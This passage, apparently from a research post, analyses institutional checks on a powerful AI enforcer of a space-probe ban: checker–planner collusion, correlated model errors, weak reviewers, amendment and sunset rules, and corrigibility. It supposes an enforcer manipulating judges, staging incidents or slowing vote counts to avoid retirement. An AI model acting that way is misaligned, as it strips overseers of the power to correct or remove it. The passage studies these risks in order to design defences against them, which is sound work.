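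He also thought a legislature should not be able to halt the executive, whose acts are often momentary, but should examine afterwards how it had carried out the laws. The checker could similarly review a short lock after the event, but insist on approving any irreversible action in advance.

The opposite danger is a checker that approves everything. Madison feared that an official with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. If a checker has approved 10,000 orders in a row, the planner may be very careful, or the checker may be failing to catch bad orders. Human supervisors could test the checker by mixing in orders that clearly exceed the mandate and seeing whether it rejects them.

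The planner and the checker can in effect collude without coordinating. If both classify any machine that prints its own spare parts as "self-replicating", the checker will approve every order against an asteroid mine that uses such machines, and all the signatures will be valid.

### Separate systems for separate threats

The essay also considers giving each threat its own system. One might guard against pathogens, another might guard against unsafe AI, a third might negotiate between countries, and a fourth could enforce the probe ban.

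Each system would then need only its own equipment, so the pathogen system would have no means of disabling rockets and the probe system would have no reason to take blood samples. But their orders could conflict. Suppose a virus escapes on the miners' station and the pathogen system orders every healthy person to leave on the next ship, but the probe system has grounded that ship. Neither system has authority over the other, so somebody must rank the threats in advance or decide between them when a conflict arises.

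The miners also get no second opinion, because the pathogen system has no reason to examine an order about probes. Each system therefore has a monopoly in its own field. The system that polices AI would probably come to dominate the rest, because it decides which systems may exist and how capable they may become. To prevent this, the mandate could bar that system from acting against the other enforcers without a court's approval.

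### An American and a Chinese watchman

If the United States and China cannot agree on one system, the essay suggests that each build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversees everyone else. The essay leaves open how they would settle disputes.

The miners belong to no signatory state, so the American watchman has authority over them. Suppose it orders them to stay in dock, but they have just agreed to sell their ore to China. The Chinese watchman treats the order as an American attempt to control the ore trade and moves to protect the cargo ship, so two very powerful AIs now confront each other. Montesquieu tells of the Molossi, an ancient people who tried to limit royal power by having two kings. He writes that "they wanted rivals, and they created enemies," and that the arrangement weakened the state more than the monarchy.

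Collusion is just as likely. If the United States and China both want to claim stars, each country's enforcer could ignore the other country's probes while strictly enforcing the ban against everyone else. The rivalry protects the two founding countries from each other, but it doesn't protect the miners.

The watchmen could share decisions by letting either ground a ship alone or by requiring both to agree. Suppose each misses 1% of illegal launches and wrongly objects to 5% of legal ones, and their errors are independent. If either can ground a ship alone, they miss only 0.01% of illegal launches but ground almost 10% of legal ships. If both must agree, they ground only 0.25% of legal ships but miss about 2% of illegal launches. A compromise would let either watchman impose a short hold but require both to agree before anyone damaged the ship. A third party would still have to rule when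 the hold expired.

One reader of the essay imagined a council of AIs and human overseers set up by a coalition of world powers. The council would have to watch its own founders constantly, because each would be tempted to break away and seize a decisive advantage. The reader doubted the arrangement would be stable for long but thought it might be a step towards something better.

### Separate territories

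Another reader preferred to give each watchman its own territory and let people move freely to the one that suited them. This would restore remedies that are missing under a singleton, such as emigration and the example of better-run neighbours. Madison saw a similar benefit in American federalism, where the states and the national government control each other and each is also divided internally.

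Deadlock is rare under this arrangement because only one watchman decides each case. But if the watchman in the asteroid belt refuses the miners a licence, they can tow their ship to Saturn, where a more lenient watchman grants them one. Shipowners on Earth already register their vessels in countries with convenient rules. Since one self-copying probe is enough to defeat the ban, the most lenient watchman would set the policy for everybody. The reader accepted that some watchmen might let people get past them into space, and saw this as protection against global tyranny.

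The watchmen could close the gap by agreeing to honour one another's refusals, but then every miner would again face a single policy. Separate territories therefore work far better against harms that stay where they start, such as a local dictatorship, than against probes.

### When diversity helps

In Forethought's plan for an AI in every star system, all the copies might share the same flaw. Designers could reduce this risk by building very different systems to enforce the same policy, but each additional design might introduce a serious flaw of its own.

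Suppose there are ten territories, and any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. The territories can share one design or have ten independent ones.

| | One shared design | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one territory has a flawed enforcer | 1% | 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1% | 0.01^10 = 10^−20 |
| Average share of territories with a flawed enforcer | 1% | 1% |

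Diversity doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes at least one failure almost ten times as likely and makes it practically impossible for every part of the enforcer to fail at once. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the flaw does.

Having different enforcers in the ten territories helps if a flawed one turns on the people it governs, because the other nine territories will probably survive to take in refugees, learn what went wrong and perhaps help the tenth. This matters only if losing all ten territories is more than ten times as bad as losing one, which seems right because nobody would be left to recover from a total loss.

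If a flawed enforcer lets somebody trigger vacuum decay or release a probe that spreads without limit, a single failure may ruin everything. In that case, using ten designs instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 9.6%. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. With the 10^15 inhabited systems of the earlier example, each enforcer would need a lifetime chance of failure far below one in 10^15. Spreading different designs across the colonies does not lower the expected number of failures.

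Putting different designs in the *same* territory works better. Suppose three systems guard each territory, and the machinery does only what at least two of them agree on. One flawed system then can't attack the inhabitants or let a probe out by itself. The chance that at least two of the three are flawed is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single system. This reduces both risks, as long as the machinery follows the vote and the flaws are independent.

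### Models that make the same mistakes

AI systems from different companies learn from much the same text, by similar methods, and often on the same chips, so they may share flaws. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared flaw makes all ten designs fail, the figure of 10^−20 is too low by a factor of at least 10^17.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Using more accurate models as enforcers may therefore make their decisions less independent of one another.

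The problem also appears in tasks that resemble an enforcer's. A checker has to interpret a legal text, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one. A planner has to predict what a ship will do, and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

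Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2. A hundred such judges would be worth only 2.5, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent judges would almost never have been. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

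Human annotators' votes on the same items were worth 5.8, which is a reason to keep people on a panel. However, the comparison is biased in the annotators' favor, because the majority vote of 100 human annotators defined the right answer.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the systems are wrong at once, in which case no vote among their answers can be right. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent systems would. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and tested it on 67 models from 21 providers. The models all failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% implied by the pairwise correlations.

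These are errors on tests, where an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key can make every model look wrong at once. None of the studies measured whether several AIs would turn against people together, and nobody knows how likely that is. Still, the studies are good evidence against assuming that AIs fail independently. If half of each enforcer's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the two-out-of-three vote reduces the risk only to about 0.5%, instead of the 0.03% expected if they failed independently.

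Designers should therefore measure how often the whole group fails on the same disputed orders, rather than count the companies or countries involved. They could also include a member that works differently from the others, such as a simple program that compares a ship's fuel with its declared route, or a human inspector. Madison's advice about appointments also applies to training. Different people should choose the data and methods for each system, and they should have as little contact with each other as possible.

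### Human courts and AI-assisted panels

When the watchmen disagree, or the miners challenge a unanimous decision, a review body must settle the case. A human court is the obvious candidate. It could not decide within ten hours whether the ship is a probe, but it could review a 24-hour lock and decide whether to extend it. Judges can also check procedure without being experts on engines, including whether the enforcer gave specific reasons, whether it could have inspected the ship earlier, and whether it treated a Chinese or American ship the same way.

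One reader of the night-watchman essay doubted that a better judge would solve much, because powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, although they could have found people with little stake in the outcome. The reader also thought it might be impossible for an AI to be more impartial than the best human judges. If the reader is right, getting powerful parties to obey a court is harder than finding a fair one.

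Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a hierarchy of human commissions for AI cases. National bodies might form the lowest level and ask higher ones for guidance on new principles. The commissioners would gradually receive AI tools for forecasting the consequences of an AI's actions and uncovering attempts to deceive them. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn that using AI to control AI is risky and would limit it to tasks that people understand well.

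A court's choice of AI assistant matters as much as its choice of commissioners. If the enforcer's maker also supplies the assistant, the judges may get the same opinion from both systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A court would do better to let the miners bring an assistant from another maker, and to write down its own view before consulting either assistant.

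### Predicting what a panel would decide

The night-watchman essay also suggests that the AI could resolve unclear cases by simulating a named panel of people and following whatever they would agree on. This would be fast enough to decide a case about a ship that leaves in ten minutes, and the simulated panel could hear millions of cases without tiring.

But nobody can check the enforcer's prediction of what a panel would decide if the panel never meets. The enforcer would be judging its own case and attributing the result to respected people. Those people might have changed their minds after listening to the miners, but the prediction depends on what the enforcer thinks the miners would say. The essay also suggests predicting a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by how much power each has. The cooperative has almost none, so that method would give its interests almost no weight.

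Simulation is safer if the panel exists and has the last word, as the court does in Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme. The enforcer could act provisionally on its prediction, and the miners could then demand a real hearing. The panel should also decide a random sample of other cases without seeing the predictions. If the enforcer mispredicts 5% of verdicts, a sample of 100 cases will almost certainly include an error, since the chance of finding none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it mispredicts one verdict in a thousand, the same sample will probably include no errors (0.999^100 ≈ 90%). Sampling therefore works for everyday engine locks but is poorly suited to rare decisions, such as whether to use lethal force.

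### How a weaker reviewer can judge a stronger system

Any human court, and many AI reviewers, would be less capable than the enforcer. Kim and colleagues show that a model judging a stronger model's answers underrates it, because the judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. The judge also accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. A weaker reviewer may therefore block the enforcer when the enforcer is right about the miners' ship, and approve its order when both make the same mistake.

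Better statistics can only partly correct this. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if a judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. If properly assessing an enforcer would otherwise take 1,000 cases with known answers, it would still take at least 500 with such a reviewer.

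Review is easier if the enforcer has to break its argument into claims that other people can check. A court may be unable to follow a simulation of the ship's route through the outer solar system, but an inspector can weigh the fuel and find out whether the equipment can copy itself. The miners' own AI can look for mistakes and point the judges to the step in dispute, so that they need to understand only that step.

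Sometimes human reviewers will still not understand the enforcer's case. If the action is irreversible, the enforcer should then lose, because it has the burden of proof. This rule may let a real probe escape, since a correct argument may be too hard for any human to follow. Without the rule, though, the enforcer could win any case by making it complicated enough.

Reviewers can also check the enforcer's judgments against results. Suppose the enforcer disables 100 ships and says each time that it is 90% sure the ship is a probe. Inspectors later open all 100 and find 40 that could not copy themselves. If the enforcer's estimates were accurate, there would be about ten, so the court knows that it overstates its certainty, even if nobody understands its reasoning. However, a good record on ordinary ships is weak evidence of how the enforcer would treat a campaign to retire it.

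### Choosing the reviewers and protecting their judgment

If the enforcer chose its reviewers, they would be no check on it. If the United States and China chose them all, the miners would have little reason to expect a fair hearing. Madison made an exception to separate appointments for judges, whom other branches may choose, because judges need special skills and because life tenure soon ends any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. Montesquieu preferred temporary courts of ordinary people, and wanted those accused of serious crimes to be able to reject many of the proposed judges. He also warned that if the same assembly always sits, nobody can hope for a better one to replace it.

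A review body could combine these ideas. Governments, scientific academies and settlements with no probes of their own would each nominate people to a large pool. A lottery would pick a panel for each case, and the miners and the enforcer could each reject a few names. Members would serve one long, non-renewable term, so they would gain nothing by pleasing those who nominated them. A fund outside the enforcer's control would pay them.

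An AI may still be able to manipulate independent reviewers. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that an AI that aims to act as a court would approve has an incentive to influence the judges, which they call one of the main open problems in their proposal. One of their remedies is to let commissions revise old judgments once better tools are available and the long-term consequences are visible. This deters an AI only if its training makes later verdicts matter to it, and they admit that it might also try to influence future commissions.

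Their other remedy adapts an idea from Armstrong and O'Rorke. The AI describes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw determines whether it carries out the plan. If it does, people can compare the prediction with what happens. If it doesn't, a later, more capable commission judges the plan on paper, without the AI's actions having influenced the result. This could work for routine licences, but it would be reckless for a suspected probe because the draw might require letting the probe go.

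An enforcer's court should copy a simpler protection from ordinary courts, which forbid either side to speak to the judges in private. Everything the enforcer tells the panel would go into a record that the miners can read and answer, with protected summaries of any secret evidence. An extremely persuasive AI could still mislead people in public, but its opponents would have a chance to reply.

### Who guards the guardians

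Each reviewer may need a reviewer. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and a reader of the night-watchman essay asked the same about the watchman. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) denied that this question must lead to an endless chain of guards. He defined enforcement as successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than obeying them, and he thought a finite number of guards could achieve this in several ways.

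Some guards are honest, and Hurwicz used the term *intervenors* for those who believe in the rules and have enough power, money or respect to make others follow them. An AI that reliably wanted to keep to its mandate would be an ideal intervenor, but nobody knows how to build one. Purely physical devices can also help. Hurwicz's example is a car-park exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. Machinery that needs two keys is another such device, as long as the enforcer does not maintain it.

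Guards can also watch one another in a circle. For example, one guard protects a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third, so every guard is watched. Hurwicz added the condition that watching must make the other guard behave honestly. Three AIs with the same blind spot do not meet this condition, because each would approve the others' mistakes. Three guards who would rather share the treasure among themselves do not meet it either.

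Self-interest may lead even dishonest reviewers to expose abuses. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials advanced their careers by exposing them in a sting operation. The makers of an AI checker could similarly reward it with more computing power for each improper order it found. This would give it a reason to search thoroughly, but also to report faults that did not exist. Paying human investigators for errors that a court confirms would be safer.

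His main answer is that voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt guards, which gives the next supervisor a reason to behave. The voters need no guard above them because they are protecting themselves. This could work well for the human members of a review body, or for the governments that nominate them. It works for the enforcer only if the voters can find out what it has done and can remove it even when it objects, whereas the officials Hurwicz describes had no power to stay in office against the voters' will.

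## Changing the rule, ending the mandate and switching the enforcer off

Voters can lawfully correct a bad enforcer only if the mandate lets them change the rule or end the mandate itself. Drafters can make such changes too hard or too easy. The US Constitution is a famous example of a text that is too hard to change. Reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the last half-century and all have failed, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*. The Constitution's framers also used the amendment rules to protect the slave trade, by barring any amendment before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people.

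If a rule is too easy to change, a faction can change it for its own benefit. Suppose a bare majority of governments could amend the probe ban. A country that wanted to claim the nearest stars might persuade enough small states to exempt its probes for a week. Restoring the ban afterwards would not bring the probes back.

The ban should be hard to loosen, because a lapse of even a week may end it for good, while a ban that is too strict makes the mining cooperative wait some years. It should also be hard to give the enforcer new powers, because it may be strong enough to keep them, and easier to take powers away. These changes therefore need more than one amendment procedure.

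### How AI could make a rule permanent

So far, human institutions have decayed or ended, whatever their founders intended. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make far more durable institutions possible. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution built from such systems could pursue almost any aim, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

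Such an institution would first have to preserve what its founders meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing, but a future institution could store whole minds, perhaps emulations of human brains or AIs that had discussed hundreds of borderline cases with the drafters. Whenever somebody disputed the meaning of "self-replicating", the institution could start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it.

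The stored minds need not decay, because computers can keep several copies of a file and use the value that most copies have for each digit. If there are eleven copies and each independently has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority will have it wrong less than once in two billion times. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the file from an earthquake or a fire.

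A working AI has to keep learning, though, and learning might change its values. The institution could reset its AIs often and have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them away from that argument, or even stop all research in philosophy.

Finally, it would need overwhelming force. Loyal AIs could do every essential job, so it would survive even if soldiers or officials deserted. These AIs could also outnumber the people they watched. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution would have to control extremely destructive weapons and unauthorized space travel, since anyone who got away could build a rival civilization. The probe ban is therefore one of the few rules that a permanent dictatorship would need anyway.

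But unrestricted launches could also cause lock-in. If many groups sent probes in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting lock-in is feasible, and do not say how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution without keeping the power to change it later. Their argument assumes that developers will be able to make roughly human-level AIs reliably loyal to an aim, which nobody can do yet. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not if no aliens interfere, but that the arguments firmly support only a probability of at least 20%.

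They also don't say that stability is always bad. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. No one could overthrow an enforcer built this way, but voters could easily remove it if the voting rules were good and the enforcer respected them.

### Supermajorities and delays

The usual protection against capture is a *supermajority*, a threshold higher than half. The highest threshold is unanimity, which becomes much harder to reach as the number of voters grows. If each government has an independent 95% chance of approving a sensible amendment, the chance that five major powers all approve it is about 77% (0.95^5). The chance that all 193 members of the United Nations approve it is about 1 in 20,000 (0.95^193), although a two-thirds majority would be practically certain.

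Two thirds of the UN's members can represent less than a tenth of the world's people, so an amendment vote that counted only governments would be easy to capture. The European Union avoids this problem for much of its ordinary legislation by requiring the support of 55% of its member states, representing at least 65% of its population. Amending the probe ban could require the support of two thirds of states, representing at least two thirds of the world's people.

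Delay is another safeguard. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If a faction has a 10% chance of capturing each vote, and the two votes are independent, it has a 1% chance of capturing both. A sensible proposal with an 80% chance each time has a 64% chance of passing both. Waiting a few years matters little for a voyage that may last decades or centuries, so requiring two votes would suit any proposal to loosen the ban.

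They would be a poor way to stop an enforcer that had begun to harm people. A vote with a lower threshold could suspend one power, such as the use of lethal force, while the ban remained in effect. The threshold should not be so low that a few would-be colonizers could disarm the enforcer before a launch.

Voters are most likely to grant dangerous powers after a disaster. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, note that President George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90% after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They discuss constitutions that forbid amendments during an emergency. The probe ban could include a similar freeze on amendments that expand the enforcer's powers. If the freeze also covered amendments that reduce those powers, the enforcer could avoid retirement by finding one emergency after another.

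### Clauses that nobody may amend

A supermajority may not be enough protection when the people voting are afraid. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, with the two-thirds majority the constitution required. The government had arrested many of its opponents, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber.

Article 79(3) of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore puts some principles beyond the reach of any majority. No amendment may affect human dignity or the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, abolish the country's division into federal states, or end the states' participation in lawmaking. But under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would limit that choice.

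An unamendable clause is only as good as its writers' judgment. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery instead. If an enforcer had been upholding such a clause, abolitionists would have had no lawful way to win, and the enforcer might have blocked unlawful ways too.

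The probe ban should be amendable, because the case for it depends on facts that people may learn later, such as whether defenders have the advantage in space and whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. The ban on torture and the people's right to amend or end the mandate are better candidates for unamendable clauses.

There is an argument for making that right permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will probably enter one eventually. At 0.5% a year, the chance over 500 years is about 92% (1 − 0.995^500). A clause forbidding anyone to make the ban permanent would remove one such state. The clause would also have to protect itself from repeal, or a majority could repeal it and then make the ban permanent.

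### Mandates that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The enforcer's supporters then have to win a vote to extend its mandate, instead of its critics having to win one to end it. But renewal can become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it every year for decades.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a sunset clause that makes emergency powers harder to renew over time. After a terrorist attack, a government could use these powers for a week or two without the legislature's approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for about two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after it 70%, and every later one 80%.

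This would work well for an enforcer's exceptional powers. After a credible report of a hidden probe, for example, the enforcer might be allowed to search private workshops for two weeks, and to continue only if each renewal met a higher voting threshold than the last. It would be dangerous for the ban itself, because once renewal required 80% of the vote, 21% of the voters could end the ban and then launch a probe.

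The mandate could therefore let the enforcer's authority expire without ending the ban. If the renewal vote failed, launching without a licence would remain illegal, and human inspectors would take over enforcement. They would need to stay in practice and have access to sensors that the enforcer did not control. Their enforcement would be weaker, so this arrangement makes sense only if people could live with the extra risk for a while.

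A known expiry date also encourages people to prepare for it. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expect limits on AI training to lapse could spend the years before then getting ready to expand. Under the probe ban, rival companies might have thousands of finished ships waiting on the final day. Finke imagines raising the limits gradually. The licensing authority could likewise issue a few more licences each year instead of opening all of space at once.

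Drafters could replace the date with a condition, such as proof that colonies can defend themselves. Finke says the condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, but that accurate conditions are often hard to verify. "No serious incident for ten years" is fairly easy to check, but anyone who wanted the limits to continue could stage an incident. An enforcer trying to keep its mandate would be well placed to stage one, and it would also write the incident reports.

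For AI, Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement lasts five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. The probe ban could follow the same plan over a longer period, since nobody knows enough about interstellar warfare to write good conditions now.

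### Who votes

Under the 2025 night-watchman plan, only the major powers would vote, so the miners would have no vote. A vote of all states would also exclude them, because they belong to no signatory state. They would have a say only if individuals voted too, wherever they lived.

Later generations cannot vote on a ban adopted before they were born, but regular renewal votes would let each generation decide whether to keep it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that the living also benefit from what earlier generations built, and that frequent expiry would weaken government.

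Jefferson's calculation fails if medicine makes people immortal, because the original voters could outnumber the newcomers for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues mention immortality as one way a society's values might become fixed. To prevent this, each renewal could also require a separate majority among people who couldn't vote last time. That would not help people born after a probe had claimed their star, so the first licences should leave most stars unclaimed.

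Digital minds raise a harder problem, because whoever owned the most computers could control the amendment process by copying a digital mind billions of times. If eight billion humans and every digital mind had one vote each, a company could obtain a two-thirds majority by running 16 billion copies of one loyal supporter.

The copies could share a single vote. That seems fair when they are new, but less so after they have lived separate lives for a century. It also fails if the company trains 16 billion slightly different minds instead. Another option is to count humans and digital minds separately and require a majority in each group. The company could then block amendments by creating enough digital voters, but it could not pass any without a majority of the humans.

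Under either system, someone other than the enforcer must decide which minds qualify to vote. The night-watchman AI would prevent or audit the creation of comparable AIs, so it could influence the electorate that decides its future. Copies of the enforcer should not have a vote.

### What the proposals provide

Goertzel calls the 200-year limit on his AI Nanny somewhat arbitrary. At the end of that period, the Nanny would hand control to "a more intelligent AI" rather than to human voters, and he does not say who would build the successor or approve its goals. The Nanny must also prevent technologies that threaten its work. A more intelligent AI would probably be such a threat, so the Nanny might suppress its own successor until it had to hand over control.

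Goertzel expects the Nanny to keep its goals because nothing in its design would lead it to change them. He thinks the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. But the same stability would make its builders' mistakes hard to fix. One objection is that the Nanny would not let anyone adjust its goals. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and advises getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power.

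*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* advises against naming the United States and China in the clause that lets the major powers amend or retire the AI, because those two countries may no longer matter in 10 or 100 years. A footnote compares such a clause to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power.

Leaving out the countries' names avoids one kind of lock-in, but somebody then has to decide which countries are major powers. Wars often settled that question in the past, but the watchman would prevent them. A formula based on population and economic output would be clearer, though countries would argue about the statistics, and a very large company might have a better claim than most states. According to the essay, countries might also form a world government, which the watchman would allow if nobody used coercion. The mandate should specify whether that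 government would inherit the power to retire the watchman.

Forethought would let "legitimate authorities" update the policies of its watchmen. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, the watchmen in every star system would adopt it. A vote that included the Andromeda galaxy would take at least five million years, because the ballots and the result would each have to travel about 2.5 million light years. Somebody who discovered a new way to destroy the universe could also alert all the watchmen, who would have to act without waiting for a vote. However, a forged warning could impose a false prohibition, and even a genuine one would spread the dangerous discovery to every colony.

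Forethought's watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact, when a disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach the others. Finnveden and colleagues put this era of isolation about 150 billion years in the future. Forethought argues that most lives might come after it begins, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But this would also be the worst time to discover that a watchman will not switch off, because nobody outside its galaxy could ever come to help. Forethought concedes that switching the watchmen off would leave later people unprotected from vast suffering.

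The treaty on superintelligence proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Amending it requires only a consensus of the Executive Council. Other members can attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the Council can ignore their recommendations. These rules make the treaty hard to weaken, but they leave most of the countries it binds without a vote on amendments.

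### Leaving a treaty and leaving an enforcer

Most arms treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaties Finke surveyed mainly cover countries that want to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose, and have few provisions for ending it once it has.

A right to leave makes governments more willing to join, because they can change their minds later. It also lets a country prepare a violation lawfully. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still do not recognize that withdrawal. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build the defences the treaty forbade.

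The notice period for leaving an agreement determines who has time to react. Finke recommends four months for an agreement to limit AI, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to construct a large data centre. If a country outside the agreement starts building one, the members can then leave in time to stay ahead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil, requires six months.

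Scher and colleagues require a country to wait twelve months before leaving. During that year it must remove its AI chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Once it leaves, it gives up its rights in the organization but is still bound by the prohibition, and it can be sabotaged or attacked militarily if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

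The probe ban would need the same arrangement, because a single country allowed to launch probes could defeat it. A government might withdraw its money, inspectors and nominees to the review body, but its companies would still need licences. Finke would omit the right of withdrawal if no outsider could catch up with the members, as would normally be the case under an effective enforcer.

If the treaty did not mention withdrawal, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would generally not allow it, unless the parties had intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. The parties could still end the treaty if they all agreed. One party could also leave after an unforeseen change of circumstances, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transformed its remaining obligations. If fear of attack was the main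 reason for signing, proof that colonies could easily defend themselves might meet the first condition, but it would not obviously meet the second.

A great power can break an ordinary treaty if it accepts damage to its reputation and perhaps some sanctions, but it could not break one that a stronger enforcer upheld. Governments would therefore have to treat their signatures as permanent, and they would bargain much harder before signing.

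### What happens when the mandate ends

The commenter who raised this problem with the night-watchman essay observed that the default when talks fail also shapes any negotiation about ending the mandate. A side can demand more when it has a better alternative to an agreement.

Suppose two powers are negotiating over 100 nearby stars, and they split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If the ban expires when talks fail, they will race. The power with better rockets would take 60 stars, the other would take 20, and the race would use up the resources of the remaining 20. Agreement saves those 20 and each side gets 10 of them, making the final division 70 to 30. If the ban continues when talks fail, neither side gets anything without a deal, so they divide the stars 50 to 50.

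The expiry clause is therefore worth 20 stars to the stronger power, which would insist on it before signing. The weaker power would refuse to sign a mandate with it. The essay proposes leaving the allocation of space to wiser people later, but choosing an expiry clause already decides much of that allocation.

The terms for ending the mandate would affect negotiations for as long as it lasts. If the ban expires in 50 years, the stronger power has little reason to make concessions in year 10. The weaker one has a reason to build shipyards, since a better position in the eventual race would improve its share of any deal. The ban would then delay the launches, but countries would keep competing to prepare for them. If the ban lasts until everyone agrees to end it, a country that cares little about space can demand something in return for its consent. In both cases, the miners get nothing because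 they have neither a fleet nor a veto.

The AI Futures Project's plan for space keeps existing property rights. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, argues that this would turn the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent ownership of the cosmos, with some people buying other people's galaxies. Everybody might be rich by today's standards, but ownership of almost everything would depend on an accident of timing.

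A default would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have the best rockets. Under the mandate, for instance, every living person might receive an equal, non-transferable share of a small number of stars if talks fail, while the rest remain closed. Governments that expected to win the race would still object, but today they can only guess who will win. The commenter thought the powers might still reach a compromise if the gains were large enough.

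### An enforcer that defends its rule against amendment

An enforcer told to protect its rule may treat a lawful amendment as an attack. Suppose voters propose to abolish licences, and the enforcer expects 4,000 launches over the next century as a result. If its goal is to prevent unlicensed launches, each of these would count as a failure. The enforcer might resist without force by questioning signatures, taking a long time to verify the count, or publishing an alarming report just before the vote.

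The drafters can reduce this conflict by telling the enforcer to uphold whatever rule the lawful procedure has most recently approved, rather than to prevent unlicensed launches. A launch that the new rule permits then no longer counts as a failure. Judges similarly apply this year's statute even if last year's was stricter.

This wording creates a different incentive. If the enforcer expects three violations while the ban is in force and none after its repeal, it can improve its record by campaigning for repeal. Designers could remove that incentive by adjusting the score so that the enforcer expects the same total either way, a method called *utility indifference*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out its weakness in *Corrigibility* (2015). An AI that does not care whether people press its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. Likewise, an indifferent enforcer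 would have no reason to rig the vote, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken voting system.

The enforcer could have a separate duty to protect the vote, but it would then be policing elections about itself. Human officials should do that job. A clause along these lines would cover the main points:

The enforcer upholds the rule currently in force. Its mandate includes any certified amendment, even one that narrows the rule, replaces the enforcer or ends its work. The enforcer may not try to make any amendment more or less likely, and may comment on one only by answering questions in public. It has no part in certifying the result.

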